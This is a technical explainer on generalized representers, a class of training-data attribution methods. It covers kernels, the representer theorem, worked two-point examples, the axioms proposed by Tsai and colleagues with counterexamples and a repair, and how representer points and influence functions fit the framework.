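# Generalized representers: explaining model predictions by weighted kernels over training examples

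## How can a prediction be traced to training examples?

Training-data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by its bearing on what the trained model does. Generalized representers are a class of attribution methods that explain a single prediction. Each score is the product of a weight for the training example, which is the same for every test point, and the similarity between the training example and the test point being explained. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar of Carnegie Mellon University defined the class in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (NeurIPS 2023), where they call the task sample-based explanation.

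Suppose a classifier marks a harmless comment as toxic. Feature attribution, the more familiar kind of explanation, identifies words in the comment that contributed to the prediction. Training-data attribution identifies comments in the training set that contributed to it. If one of the most influential comments is mislabelled, a developer can correct its label.

Formally, a model f takes an input x and returns one real number. Its training set holds n pairs (x_i, y_i) of input and label. An attribution method takes f, the training set and a test point x, and returns n scores, one per training example. Write φ(i→x) for the score of example i. A positive score means that the example pushed the prediction up, a negative one that it pushed the prediction down. (The single output only keeps the notation light; for classifiers with many classes, each example gets one weight per class.) A generalized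 representer is any method whose scores have the form

φ(i→x) = α_i K(x_i, x).

Tsai and colleagues call α_i the global importance of the example and K(x_i, x) its local importance.

Tsai and colleagues saw a gap in how researchers justify such scores. One good test of an explanation is whether it helps somebody do a job, but tests with real users are expensive, especially while a method is still being developed. Axioms, which are conditions fixed in advance that any acceptable score must meet, are a less expensive check. Work on feature attribution had relied on axioms for years, mostly through the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for splitting a group's winnings among its members. Axioms for scoring training examples were rare. Data Shapley, a 2019 method by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, applied the Shapley axioms to training data, but it values an example by its effect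 on the model's overall performance, so it has no separate score for each test prediction. Tsai and colleagues proposed axioms for per-prediction scores and argued that these axioms lead to the product form above.

### Kernels and the representer theorem

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how alike they are. Not every similarity measure qualifies. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, require that the number be an inner product of features:

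K(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩,

where the feature map Φ turns an input into a list of features, possibly an infinitely long one. Text gives a simple case. Let Φ record which words a comment contains, and K counts the words that two comments share. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), equals 1 for two identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its feature list is infinite, yet evaluating the formula takes little more work than measuring a distance.

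The Gram matrix is the table of kernel values for every pair among n points, K_ij = K(x_i, x_j). For any kernel this table is symmetric and positive semi-definite, which means that for all numbers c_1, …, c_n

Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j K_ij ≥ 0.

The left side is the squared length of the vector Σ_i c_i Φ(x_i), so it cannot be negative. Some plausible-looking tables fail this condition. For example, if a table for two points has 1 on the diagonal and 2 off it, the choice c = (1, −1) gives 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −2, so no features could produce those similarities. Hofmann and colleagues call a matrix that meets the condition "positive definite", while *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) calls it "positive semidefinite".

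Hold one training point fixed and K(x_i, ·) becomes a function of the other input. With a Gaussian kernel it is a bump centred on x_i. Weighted sums of such functions, together with their limits, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. In plain words, this is the collection of functions that the kernel can build. The space also has a measure of size. For a function g = Σ_i α_i K(x_i, ·) the squared norm is

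‖g‖² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j K(x_i, x_j),

and with common kernels a function that wiggles more has a larger norm. The word "reproducing" refers to a convenient property: the inner product of g with the function K(x, ·) is just the value g(x).

Now choose a function from this space to fit some data, by minimizing its loss on n training points plus a penalty that grows with its norm. The space may have infinitely many dimensions, and the best function could in principle contain bumps centred anywhere. By the representer theorem it never does. Every minimizer has the form

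g(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x_i, x),

with one term for each training point and no others. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba had an early version for squared loss. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, extended it to arbitrary losses and to any penalty that strictly increases with the norm, and Tsai and colleagues rely on their version.

The proof splits a candidate function into a part built from the training points' kernel functions and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder is zero at every training point by the reproducing property, so it cannot change the loss. A nonzero remainder would increase the norm, so a minimizer has none.

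Hofmann and colleagues stress the computational benefit of reducing a search through an infinite-dimensional space to a search for n numbers. For attribution, the form of the solution matters more, because a fitted kernel model's prediction is already a sum with one term per training example, each a weight times a similarity.

Neural networks do not come out of such a fit. Tsai and colleagues therefore use a surrogate, a kernel model that imitates the trained network f. They pick a kernel and minimize, over functions g in its RKHS,

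(1/n) Σ_i L(g(x_i), f(x_i)) + (λ/2) ‖g‖²,

where L is a loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The targets are the network's own outputs f(x_i), not the labels. The theorem applies to g, so the n terms add up to g(x) exactly. They account for f(x) only as far as the surrogate matches the network at that test point, and this depends heavily on the kernel. A few other models need no surrogate: *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) derives a representer theorem for sparse models and for the low-rank models common in recommender systems, and splits their predictions directly.

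### A two-point example

When L is half the squared difference, the surrogate fit is kernel ridge regression. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describe it as a search for a smooth function with a small squared error, in which the penalty decides how smooth. The weights then have a closed form, which *Geometric Learning with Positively Decomposable Kernels* (2023) gives as a consequence of the representer theorem:

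α = (K + nλI)⁻¹ t,

where K is the Gram matrix, I the identity matrix and t the list of target values, here the network's outputs at the training points.

Take two training points, A and B. Each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. The network outputs 1 at A and −1 at B, and nλ = 0.5. The matrix to invert has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. Multiplying it by (1, −1) returns (1, −1), so the weights are α_A = 1 and α_B = −1. A test point with similarity 0.8 to A and 0.4 to B gets

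φ(A→x) = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and φ(B→x) = −1 × 0.4 = −0.4,

and the surrogate predicts their sum, 0.4.

The surrogate matches the network only loosely in this case. At A it predicts 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of the network's output, because the penalty shrinks the fit towards zero. Without the penalty, the weights would be 2 and −2, the surrogate would match the network at both training points, and the scores at the test point would double to 1.6 and −0.8. The size of a score therefore depends partly on how strong a penalty the user picks.

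### Dividing a prediction and removing an example

Deleting A and refitting the surrogate to B alone, with the same ridge term of 0.5, lowers the prediction by about 0.67, not 0.8, because B's weight also changes. That weight becomes −1/1.5, about −0.67, and the prediction becomes 0.4 × −0.67, about −0.27. While A was in the set, it added 0.5 to the surrogate's value at B, so B's weight had to be more negative to bring that value back down.

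Deleting B instead gives A a weight of 0.67 and raises the prediction by 0.13, from 0.4 to 0.53. That is about a third of the 0.4 rise we would expect from B's score of −0.4.

| Training point | Weight | Similarity to x | Contribution to prediction | Change in prediction if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.67 |
| B | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.13 |

These are answers to two different questions. One is how a prediction divides among the training examples, where the parts must add up to the prediction (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4). The other is how the prediction would change if an example were missing. Those changes need not add up to the prediction, and in this case they don't.

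An example's contribution to a prediction and the effect of deleting it differ much more when the training set contains duplicates. Suppose the training set is two copies of one example, each with network output 1, the ridge term is still 0.5, and the test point is the same input. Each copy gets weight 0.4 and contributes 0.4, half of the prediction of 0.8. Deleting one copy raises the other's weight to 0.67, so the prediction drops by only 0.13. A ranking of examples by how much the model relies on them may therefore differ from a ranking of which examples to delete.

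Even the refit only approximates removing A from the training set, because it holds the network's output at B fixed at −1, and retraining without A might change that output too.

Existing attribution methods fall into two broad families. Retraining-based methods directly measure the effect of removing a group of training examples by training the model with and without them and comparing the predictions. Testing each of n examples separately takes n extra training runs. Gradient-based methods avoid this retraining by comparing gradients, which measure how small changes to the parameters would change the model's output or loss at a given example. Representer points, influence functions and TracIn are all gradient-based, and Tsai and colleagues show that most gradient-based methods are generalized representers or closely related to them.

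### How the remaining weights adjust

Refitting by hand was enough to find B's new weight in the two-point example. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) derives the adjustment for a much wider class of models. It starts from influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would change if some training data were removed. The usual calculation solves a linear system with one unknown per parameter, which is often infeasible for a large network. The paper rewrites this system with one unknown for each output on each training example.

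Their result covers models that train much as their linearization does. The linearization replaces the network by a straight-line approximation around some reference parameters θ′, usually those at the start of training:

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ′) + ∇f(x, θ′)(θ − θ′).

Train this with a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ′‖² and set the derivative of the objective to zero. The fitted parameters turn out to differ from θ′ by a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients, and the prediction is

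f_lin(x) = f(x, θ′) + Σ_i α_i K(x_i, x).

The kernel is the inner product of the network's gradients at the two inputs, known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The weight α_i is −1/(nλ) times the derivative of the loss at example i with respect to the model's output. The prediction is the starting output f(x, θ′) plus the sum of each training example's weight times its similarity to x.

Now delete some examples and train again. If the loss is convex in the model's output, λ is positive and the training examples' gradients are linearly independent, then the retrained model is unique and differs from the old one only in the weights. A deleted example's weight goes to zero, so its change Δα_i is −α_i. A remaining example's weight shifts by the difference between its new scaled loss derivative and its old one. The prediction at x changes by

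Σ_i K(x_i, x) Δα_i,

where the sum runs over the deleted examples and the remaining ones alike. For the deletion of A above, the weight changes are −1 for A and 0.33 for B, and the formula gives −0.8 + 0.13 = −0.67. (Sun and Valaee hold λ fixed and not nλ, so in their set-up the ridge term would halve to 0.25 along with the data. B's weight would then settle at −0.8 and the prediction would fall by 0.72.)

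The deleted part of the sum is exactly the negative of the deleted examples' scores, which are known from the original fit. The rest is harder to compute because each remaining weight depends on all the others through the Gram matrix. Sun and Valaee estimate the changes in the remaining weights together by solving one linear system, which amounts to a single Newton step from the original fit. The step is exact for squared loss and approximate for other losses. The system has one row per remaining example and output, so it gets smaller as more examples are deleted, and its size does not depend on the number of parameters.

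They tested the method on two linearized networks, one trained on 2,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and the other on 2,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, deleting between 10 and 90 percent of the data. It generally ran faster than the calculation in parameter space and came about as close to the retrained model. They also deleted half of the training data for infinitely wide networks, whose NTK has an exact formula, and the method accurately estimated the resulting changes in output at ten test points.

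Predictions are harder to trace in ordinary networks. On a nonlinear network that told handwritten 3s from 8s, both versions of influence functions matched retraining well when λ was large, because a strong penalty keeps the parameters near θ′, where the linearization holds. Both became unreliable when λ was small. But larger values of λ also lowered the network's test accuracy, so in this experiment the most reliable estimates were for less accurate models. Memory is also a limit, because the NTK matrix has a row and a column for every pair of example and output. For 50,000 images in ten classes, it would need 250 billion entries. Sun and Valaee suggest that fine-tuned models are more promising, because fine-tuning a pretrained network may leave its parameters close to where they began.

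## Do the axioms force a weight times a kernel?

A fitted kernel model automatically gives scores of the form α_i K(x_i, x). Tsai and colleagues make the stronger claim that any attribution method that meets a few reasonable conditions must have this form, whatever model it explains. They propose six axioms and state in Theorem 7 that a method satisfies five of them if and only if its scores are weights times a kernel. As printed, the theorem is false in both directions. Most of the argument is sound, though, and a small change to the axioms repairs the theorem for examples whose score on themselves is not zero.

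### The six axioms

Scores between training examples are enough to illustrate most of the axioms. Each row below lists one example's scores for the predictions at three training examples, P, Q and R.

| Effect of | on P | on Q | on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| R | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 |

The diagonal holds the self-scores, φ(i→i). The table need not be symmetric. Here, Q has twice as much effect on P as P has on Q.

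Efficiency means that the scores add up to the prediction, for every model f and test point x:

Σ_i φ(i→x) = f(x).

Tsai and colleagues take this axiom from the Shapley value.

Self-explanation concerns examples with no effect on themselves:

if φ(i→i) = 0, then φ(i→x) = 0 for every x.

Their reason is that a label with no influence on the prediction for its own example should not influence any other prediction.

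Symmetric zero makes the absence of an effect mutual:

if φ(i→i) ≠ 0, φ(j→j) ≠ 0 and φ(i→j) = 0, then φ(j→i) = 0.

Here they think of two examples without effect on each other as orthogonal, like perpendicular vectors.

Symmetric cycle applies to any closed loop of training examples t_1, …, t_k, with t_{k+1} = t_1. The product of the scores must be the same in both directions:

Π_i φ(t_i→t_{i+1}) = Π_i φ(t_{i+1}→t_i).

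For P, Q and R, the product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 in one direction around the cycle and 0.2 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.24 in the other. The ratios φ(i→j)/φ(j→i) then multiply like consistent exchange rates. The ratio is 2 between Q and P and 1.5 between R and Q, so it must be 2 × 1.5 = 3 between R and P. Tsai and colleagues present the axiom as a looser version of symmetry and compare it to a conservation law, in which the result does not depend on the path.

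Continuity means that φ(i→x′) approaches φ(i→x) as x′ approaches x. A tiny change to the test point should not cause a large change in its explanation.

Irreducibility is a condition on determinants. For every set of training examples,

det [φ(i→j)] ≥ 0.

For P and Q, the determinant is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. This axiom is hard to put in everyday terms. According to Tsai and colleagues, it holds if each example's self-score is larger than the combined sizes of its effects on all the others. P, Q and R meet this condition.

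### Comparison with the Shapley axioms

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) present Data Shapley, which values a training example by how much it adds to a model's performance across many subsets of the data. They write V(S) for the performance of a model trained on a subset S, and they impose three conditions on the values. An example that never changes V gets the value zero. Two examples that always add the same amount to V get the same value. When V is a sum of separate performance scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for each score.

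The condition on sums also allows a value for a single test point, since performance is usually a sum of losses over test points. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) computes such values, and its scores add up to the reduction in loss at one validation point over the training run. Generalized representers can also handle one test point at a time, but they explain the model's output rather than its loss, so they don't need the test point's true label.

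| Shapley axiom | Closest of the six axioms | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Null player: no effect on V for any subset, so value zero | Self-explanation | Depends only on the example's self-score, not on retraining |
| Symmetry: interchangeable examples get equal values | Symmetric cycle | Does not give interchangeable examples equal scores |
| Linearity: values add when performance scores add | None | |
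| Efficiency: values add up to total performance | Efficiency | Scores add up to the model's output |

Tsai and colleagues compare their cycle axiom to Shapley's symmetry, but the two are only loosely similar. If two identical training examples each have weight 0.4, moving all the weight to one copy, for weights of 0.8 and 0, leaves the sum of the scores unchanged at every test point. Shapley's symmetry would rule out these unequal weights, but none of the six axioms does.

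The lack of a linearity axiom may not be a drawback. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored a ranking of players by adding the players from the top down and summing the performance after each addition. They found two four-player games where the Shapley value gives the best possible ranking for each game separately, but the worst possible ranking for the sum of the two games.

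Another difference between the two frameworks is that Theorem 7 does not use efficiency, while the Shapley value needs it for uniqueness. Ghorbani and Zou state that their three conditions determine the values up to a constant factor, but leave-one-out, V(D) − V(D without i), meets all three and is not a multiple of the Shapley value. Li and colleagues explain that relaxing efficiency allows a family of alternatives called semi-values.

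### From scores to weights and a kernel

By Theorem 7, a method satisfies self-explanation, symmetric zero, symmetric cycle, continuity and irreducibility for any training set exactly when

φ(i→x) = α_i K(x_i, x)

for some weights α_i and some continuous kernel K. The harder direction starts from the scores and has to find the weights.

Examples with a self-score of zero get weight 0, because the self-explanation axiom makes all their scores zero. We link two of the remaining examples if each has a non-zero effect on the other. Two of these examples without a link have no effect on each other, by the symmetric zero axiom. The links divide the remaining examples into connected groups. We pick one reference example r in each group and give it weight 1.

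If the scores really are weights times a symmetric kernel, the kernel cancels from the ratio φ(i→j)/φ(j→i) and leaves α_i/α_j. The scores of a linked pair therefore reveal the ratio of their weights. For an example i further from the reference, multiply the ratios along a path of links p_1, …, p_k that leads to r:

α_i = [φ(i→p_1)/φ(p_1→i)] × … × [φ(p_k→r)/φ(r→p_k)].

(Tsai and colleagues print each fraction upside down in the definition, but use it this way up in the next step of the proof.)

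With P as the reference, Q has weight 1/0.5 = 2. R's weight is 3 whether we compute it directly from P, as 0.6/0.2, or through Q, as (1.2/0.8) × 2. The two results agree because the two routes form a closed loop, and the cycle axiom makes the products around the loop equal in both directions.

Now divide each row of the table by its weight.

| Similarity | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
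| Q | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The resulting table is symmetric, and the cycle axiom guarantees this in general. To be a kernel, the table must also be positive semi-definite. A symmetric table is positive semi-definite exactly when the sub-table for every subset of its points has a non-negative determinant, which irreducibility is meant to ensure. Continuity of the scores is meant to make the kernel continuous.

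### Two counterexamples

The counterexamples and the repair that follow are original calculations, not results from the cited papers, so each step appears in full.

For a single example, the determinant in the irreducibility axiom is the self-score, so the axiom requires φ(i→i) ≥ 0. Since K(x_i, x_i) is never negative, an example with a negative weight violates the axiom unless K(x_i, x_i) is zero. Negative weights are common. One weight proposed by Tsai and colleagues is minus the derivative of the training loss with respect to the model's output. For logistic loss this equals y_i − p_i, the label minus the predicted probability of class 1, so every class-0 example has the negative weight −p_i. Scores of the form α_i K(x_i, x) can therefore violate the axioms, and the "if" direction fails.

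For this direction, Tsai and colleagues derive irreducibility from Mercer's theorem, which is about the table of kernel values rather than the table of scores. Each row of the score table is a kernel row times a weight, so the score table's determinant is the kernel table's determinant times the product of the weights, and that product can be negative.

The "if" direction does hold when no weight is negative. *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks* (Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a score with nonnegative weights to explain self-supervised models, which learn without labels. The score multiplies a kernel by the distance an example's coefficients move during fitting, and a distance cannot be negative.

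The "only if" direction needs a method that satisfies all five axioms without being a weight times a kernel. Let the inputs be single numbers, write x⁺ = max(x, 0) and x⁻ = max(−x, 0), and define

φ(x→z) = x⁺(z⁺ + ½z⁻) + x⁻(z⁻ − ½z⁺).

This is |x||z| times a factor that depends on the signs of x and z. The factor is 1 when x and z have the same sign, ½ when x is positive and z is negative, and −½ when x is negative and z is positive.

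- Continuity holds because z⁺ and z⁻ vary continuously with z.
- The self-score is x². It is zero only at x = 0, and that input has no effect anywhere, so self-explanation holds.
- Two non-zero inputs always have non-zero effects on each other, so symmetric zero holds trivially.
- A closed loop crosses from positive to negative inputs as often as from negative to positive. Reversing the loop swaps the two kinds of crossing but leaves their numbers equal, so the product is the same. If the loop includes 0, both products are zero. Symmetric cycle holds.
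- For one point, the determinant is x². For two points, it is 0 if they have the same sign and x²z² + ¼x²z² if they don't. For three or more, every row is a combination of the same two rows, so it is 0. Irreducibility holds.

The table of scores for the points 1 and −1, [[1, ½], [−½, 1]], cannot be written as weights times a kernel. Both self-scores are positive, so both weights would have to be positive. The score ½ would then make K(1, −1) positive, and the score −½ would make K(−1, 1) negative, but these two values must be equal because a kernel is symmetric.

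The surrogate for A and B in the earlier two-point example has almost the same table. Its weights were 1 and −1, and the similarity between the points was 0.5.

| Case | Table of scores | Weight times kernel? | Satisfies the five axioms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for A and B | [[1, ½], [−½, −1]] | Yes | No |
| Points 1 and −1 | [[1, ½], [−½, 1]] | No | Yes |

The tables differ only in the sign of one self-score, and the one that satisfies the axioms is not a weight times a kernel. The proof loses this sign because it defines K(x_i, x_i) as the absolute value of φ(i→i)/α_i. In both cases the path ratios give the weights 1 and −1, and the absolute value gives the kernel table [[1, ½], [½, 1]]. Multiplying by the weights recovers the scores for A and B, but for the points 1 and −1 it gives a last self-score of −1 instead of 1.

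### A repair

The axioms lack a condition on signs. McKee and Smyth (2020), in *Symmetrizable integer matrices having all their eigenvalues in the interval [-2,2]*, give the matching result for matrices. A matrix becomes symmetric under some positive rescaling if and only if it satisfies the cycle condition and each pair of opposite entries has the same sign. They build the scaling factors by multiplying ratios along paths.

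Attribution scores need a slightly different sign condition, because A and B legitimately have effects of opposite sign on each other. Their weights have opposite signs, and their self-scores reveal this. For examples with non-zero self-scores, the repair has two parts:

1. Require φ(i→j) φ(j→i) φ(i→i) φ(j→j) ≥ 0 for every pair.
2. Divide each row of the table by its self-score, and apply the determinant condition to the result.

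Dividing each row of the table by its self-score gives r_ij = φ(i→j)/φ(i→i). By the sign condition and symmetric zero, r_ij and r_ji have the same sign. The cycle axiom still holds because the division changes both products by the same factor. McKee and Smyth's result then gives positive numbers c_i and a symmetric K such that r_ij = c_i K_ij. Dividing rows by positive numbers doesn't change the sign of a determinant, so every principal minor of K is non-negative and K is positive semi-definite. The weights are α_i = φ(i→i) c_i, which have the same signs as the self-scores.

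The converse also holds. If φ(i→j) = α_i K_ij, the product in the sign condition is α_i² α_j² K_ij² K_ii K_jj, which is never negative. Dividing a row by its self-score cancels the weight, so negative weights no longer affect the determinants. A and B now satisfy the sign condition, since their product is 0.5 × (−0.5) × 1 × (−1) = 0.25. The points 1 and −1 violate it, with a product of −0.25.

Examples with a self-score of zero need separate treatment, because we cannot divide by zero. Such an example has weight 0, but other examples may still affect the prediction at its location. The published proof sets its similarity to itself to 0, and no kernel allows that alongside a non-zero similarity c to another point: the table [[0, c], [c, 1]] has determinant −c². If the kernel table K for the remaining examples is invertible, there is a way round this. List the values φ(i→x)/α_i for those examples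 in a vector k(x), and define the kernel for any two inputs as

K(x, x′) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x′).

This kernel is continuous and positive semi-definite, and it reproduces every score at every test point.

### Which axioms are desirable in themselves?

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that continuity and irreducibility serve a mainly mathematical purpose. Continuity does little harm, although together with efficiency it excludes models with discontinuous outputs, such as decision trees, because a sum of continuous scores is continuous. Irreducibility is harder to defend, because a class-0 training example should lower the class-1 score at its own location, and the axiom rules this out.

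Self-explanation is the most intuitive of the five axioms, but some sensible scores violate it. One example is the leave-one-out score for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point. Suppose the points at −0.1 and 0 have label 1 and the point at 2 has label 0. Deleting the point at 0 doesn't change the prediction there, because the point at −0.1 has the same label, but it flips the prediction at 0.98 from 1 to 0. The leave-one-out score therefore breaks the axiom, even though it correctly measures the effect of deletion.

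The cycle axiom comes close to assuming the conclusion. It requires the kind of consistent ratios one would expect if each example had a single weight that applied everywhere. Someone who doubts that one number can capture an example's importance for every test point has little reason to accept the axiom. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanations based on input features, treats choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep, and that also seems the fairest way to read Theorem 7.

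Efficiency is the only one of the six axioms that involves the model's output. If every training example has weight 1 and the kernel is Gaussian, the scores satisfy the other five axioms for any model, including one trained on different data. Those five axioms therefore constrain the form of an explanation but not its accuracy.

In data valuation, many researchers consider efficiency dispensable. Li and colleagues describe it as a normalization step that is often redundant when only the ranking of examples matters, and *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) lists null player and symmetry as the fundamental fairness axioms. Those two axioms refer to V, so they tie the values to the model's performance even without efficiency, whereas Tsai and colleagues' axioms depend on efficiency for that tie. Even when the axioms refer to performance, a score can be equitable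 without being good for selecting data, according to *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026).

### When can the scores add up to the prediction?

A generalized representer satisfies efficiency exactly only if f is a weighted sum of the functions K(x_i, ·). This is a strong requirement because n weights must reproduce f at every input. With the kernel K(x, x′) = xx′, every score at x = 0 is zero, so the scores cannot add up to f(0) unless f(0) is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, all the scores approach zero far from the training data, even where a network's output is large. Weights that match f at the training points often exist, as they did for A and B without the penalty, but they may not match it at a test point.

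*Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes two situations in which a kernel method's predictor has the required form. In one, the predictor comes from a penalized fit to which the representer theorem applies. In the other, gradient descent keeps the parameters within the span of the training examples' features. The second case depends on where training starts. When Tsai and colleagues follow gradient descent on a kernel model, the final prediction is the sum of the scores plus the initial function's output, f⁽⁰⁾(x), which is not attributed to any training example. The scores add up to the whole prediction only if that output is zero.

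Tsai and colleagues write in their introduction that the model "typically" lies in the span of the training kernels. After stating the theorem, they allow that it may not and settle for the smallest achievable error. The later statement is safer for a neural network and a kernel that the user picks freely.

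## Which weights and kernels are used, and which known methods do they give?

A generalized representer needs a weight for each training example and a kernel. Tsai and colleagues describe three ways to compute the weights and three kernels suited to neural networks. Representer points and influence functions each combine a particular choice of weights with a particular kernel, while TracIn is a sum of several such combinations.

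### Surrogate derivative

The surrogate g, the kernel model fitted to the network's outputs, comes with weights. Setting the derivative of its fitting objective to zero gives a formula for them:

α_i = −(1/nλ) ∂L(g(x_i), f(x_i)) / ∂g(x_i).

When L is half the squared difference, the weight is the gap f(x_i) − g(x_i) divided by nλ. At training point A in the two-point example, the network outputs 1 and the surrogate outputs 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. With nλ = 0.5, the weight is 0.5/0.5 = 1, as before. The formula splits the total weight of duplicate points equally in cases where any split would be possible.

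This formula doesn't use the training labels, so a mislabelled comment and a correctly labelled copy of it get the same weight, even though they pushed the network in opposite directions. This is a serious drawback when looking for wrong labels.

Fitting the surrogate also takes memory, because it needs the features of every training example. With the NTK, each feature list is as long as the network's list of parameters. Tsai and colleagues left the surrogate derivative out of their text experiments for this reason: 1.6 million gradient entries for each of about 12,000 examples make 19 billion numbers. (The Gram matrix has only 144 million entries, so solving for the weights directly would need far less memory, at the price of recomputing gradients block by block.)

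### Target derivative

The target derivative skips the surrogate and uses the network's own training loss:

α_i = −∂L(f(x_i), y_i) / ∂f(x_i).

It needs only the finished model and the labels. Two copies of a comment with opposite labels now get weights of opposite sign.

Tsai and colleagues present the target derivative as an approximation to the surrogate derivative. They argue that the surrogate's outputs should be close to the network's, and that a network with low training error has outputs close to the labels. But both derivatives are then close to zero, and their ratio can take any value. Suppose training examples A and B have labels 1 and −1, which the network matches exactly. Under squared loss, their target derivatives are both 0, while their surrogate weights are 1 and −1. Using target derivatives is better justified when the model is itself a kernel model trained on the labels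 with a penalty. Its exact weights are then the target derivatives divided by nλ, and the penalty usually prevents a perfect fit.

In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) object to scores that are zero for perfectly fitted examples. In their illustration, a kernel regression fits a training point exactly, and retraining without that point changes no predictions, even at a nearby test point. They find this counterintuitive because the training point and its neighbours jointly support the prediction. But zero correctly estimates the effect of deleting the point, and is wrong only as an account of how the prediction divides among the examples.

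### Tracking weights

Each step of gradient descent on a kernel model adds a multiple of K(x_i, ·) for every example i in the current batch. Tracking weights add up those multiples:

α_i = −Σ_t (η_t/|B_t|) ∂L(f_{t−1}(x_i), y_i) / ∂f_{t−1}(x_i),

where η_t is the learning rate at step t, |B_t| is the batch size, and the sum runs over the steps whose batch contains example i.

If a kernel model for A and B starts at zero, with both points in every batch and a learning rate of 1, A's weight is 0.5 after one step, 0.875 after two and 1.16 after three. It approaches 2, the weight from the fit without a penalty. By then the loss derivative at A is almost zero, but the sum still includes A's earlier contributions. Stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty, as Tsai and colleagues also point out.

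Their formal definition is based on the surrogate's training, with the network's outputs as targets. Their experiments use the version above, which takes less computation and is based on the network's own training with the original labels. It requires one running total per example (or one per example and output) and no saved checkpoints. Anyone who has only the finished model has to train it again to get the totals.

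Tracking weights are exact for a kernel model because its features stay fixed. A network's gradients change as it learns, so combining the accumulated weights with the kernel from the end of training is an approximation. The weight formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but Tsai and colleagues trained their text classifiers with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately. For those models, the learning rate times the loss derivative does not measure how far an example moved the network.

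### Kernels from a neural network

The **last-layer kernel** is ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, where Φ is the feature map computed by all layers before the last, treated as fixed. The model's output is f(x) = Φ(x)ᵀw, where w is the final layer's weights. The kernel takes little compute, but it does not capture how a training example changed the earlier layers.

The **NTK** uses the gradient with respect to all parameters as its features. The last-layer kernel is one part of it, because the gradient with respect to w is Φ(x). A user can evaluate the NTK at the start of training, at a checkpoint or at the end. To fit a surrogate with this kernel, Tsai and colleagues linearize the network around its final parameters θ, which adds a term f(x) − ∇f(x)ᵀθ that is not attributed to any training example. The scores therefore add up to the surrogate's prediction minus that term.

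The **inverse-Hessian kernel** puts a matrix between the two gradients:

K_H(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(x′).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. H⁻¹ divides by these eigenvalues, so shared gradient components count more in flat directions, where the parameters can move far without increasing the loss much.

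With several outputs, the kernel returns a matrix that multiplies the example's vector of weights.

### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from a network trained with a penalty λ‖w‖² on its final layer. At any point where the gradient of this objective is zero,

w = −(1/2nλ) Σ_i [∂L/∂f(x_i)] Φ(x_i).

Multiplying both sides by Φ(x) gives the prediction as a sum over training examples, where each term is a weight times a last-layer similarity. The factor of 2 disappears if the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², which Tsai and colleagues use. The network must be very close to a stationary point, though not necessarily the global minimum, so Yeh and colleagues finish training with a more precise optimizer.

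For networks trained without an L2 penalty on the final layer, Yeh and colleagues refit that layer to reproduce the network's own outputs. This is the surrogate fit with the last-layer kernel, so the representer points are the surrogate derivative times that kernel. If a network was trained with the penalty from the start, the loss derivative is computed with the true labels, so the weights are target derivatives up to a constant.

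Negative scores can help explain a model's mistakes. For example, one classifier in the paper mistook an antelope for a deer. The training images that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes together with other animals but were labeled as the other animal.

### Influence functions

Influence functions ask what happens when one example counts slightly more in training. If example i gets extra weight ε, the minimum of the training loss shifts and the parameters move by −ε H⁻¹∇L_i, where ∇L_i is the gradient of the example's loss. The output at x changes by ∇f(x)ᵀ times that movement. By the chain rule, ∇L_i is the loss derivative at f(x_i) times ∇f(x_i), so the change per unit of ε is

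φ(i→x) = −[∂L/∂f(x_i)] K_H(x_i, x).

The influence-function score is the target derivative times the inverse-Hessian kernel. Deleting a training example changes its weight in the training loss by ε = −1/n, so the score divided by n estimates how much the prediction would fall.

For a training set as small as A and B, the estimate gets the signs and order of the effects right but makes their sizes much too small. Suppose the model to explain is the kernel ridge model itself, with labels 1 and −1. The target derivatives are then 0.5 and −0.5. The inverse-Hessian similarities to the test point are n(K + nλI)⁻¹k, where k = (0.8, 0.4) lists the ordinary similarities, which gives 1 and 0.2. Dividing the scores by n = 2 gives 0.25 for A and −0.05 for B, while the true values are 0.67 and −0.13. Influence functions extrapolate from a tiny change in weight, so they do not account for the growth in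 the model's error at A as A's weight falls.

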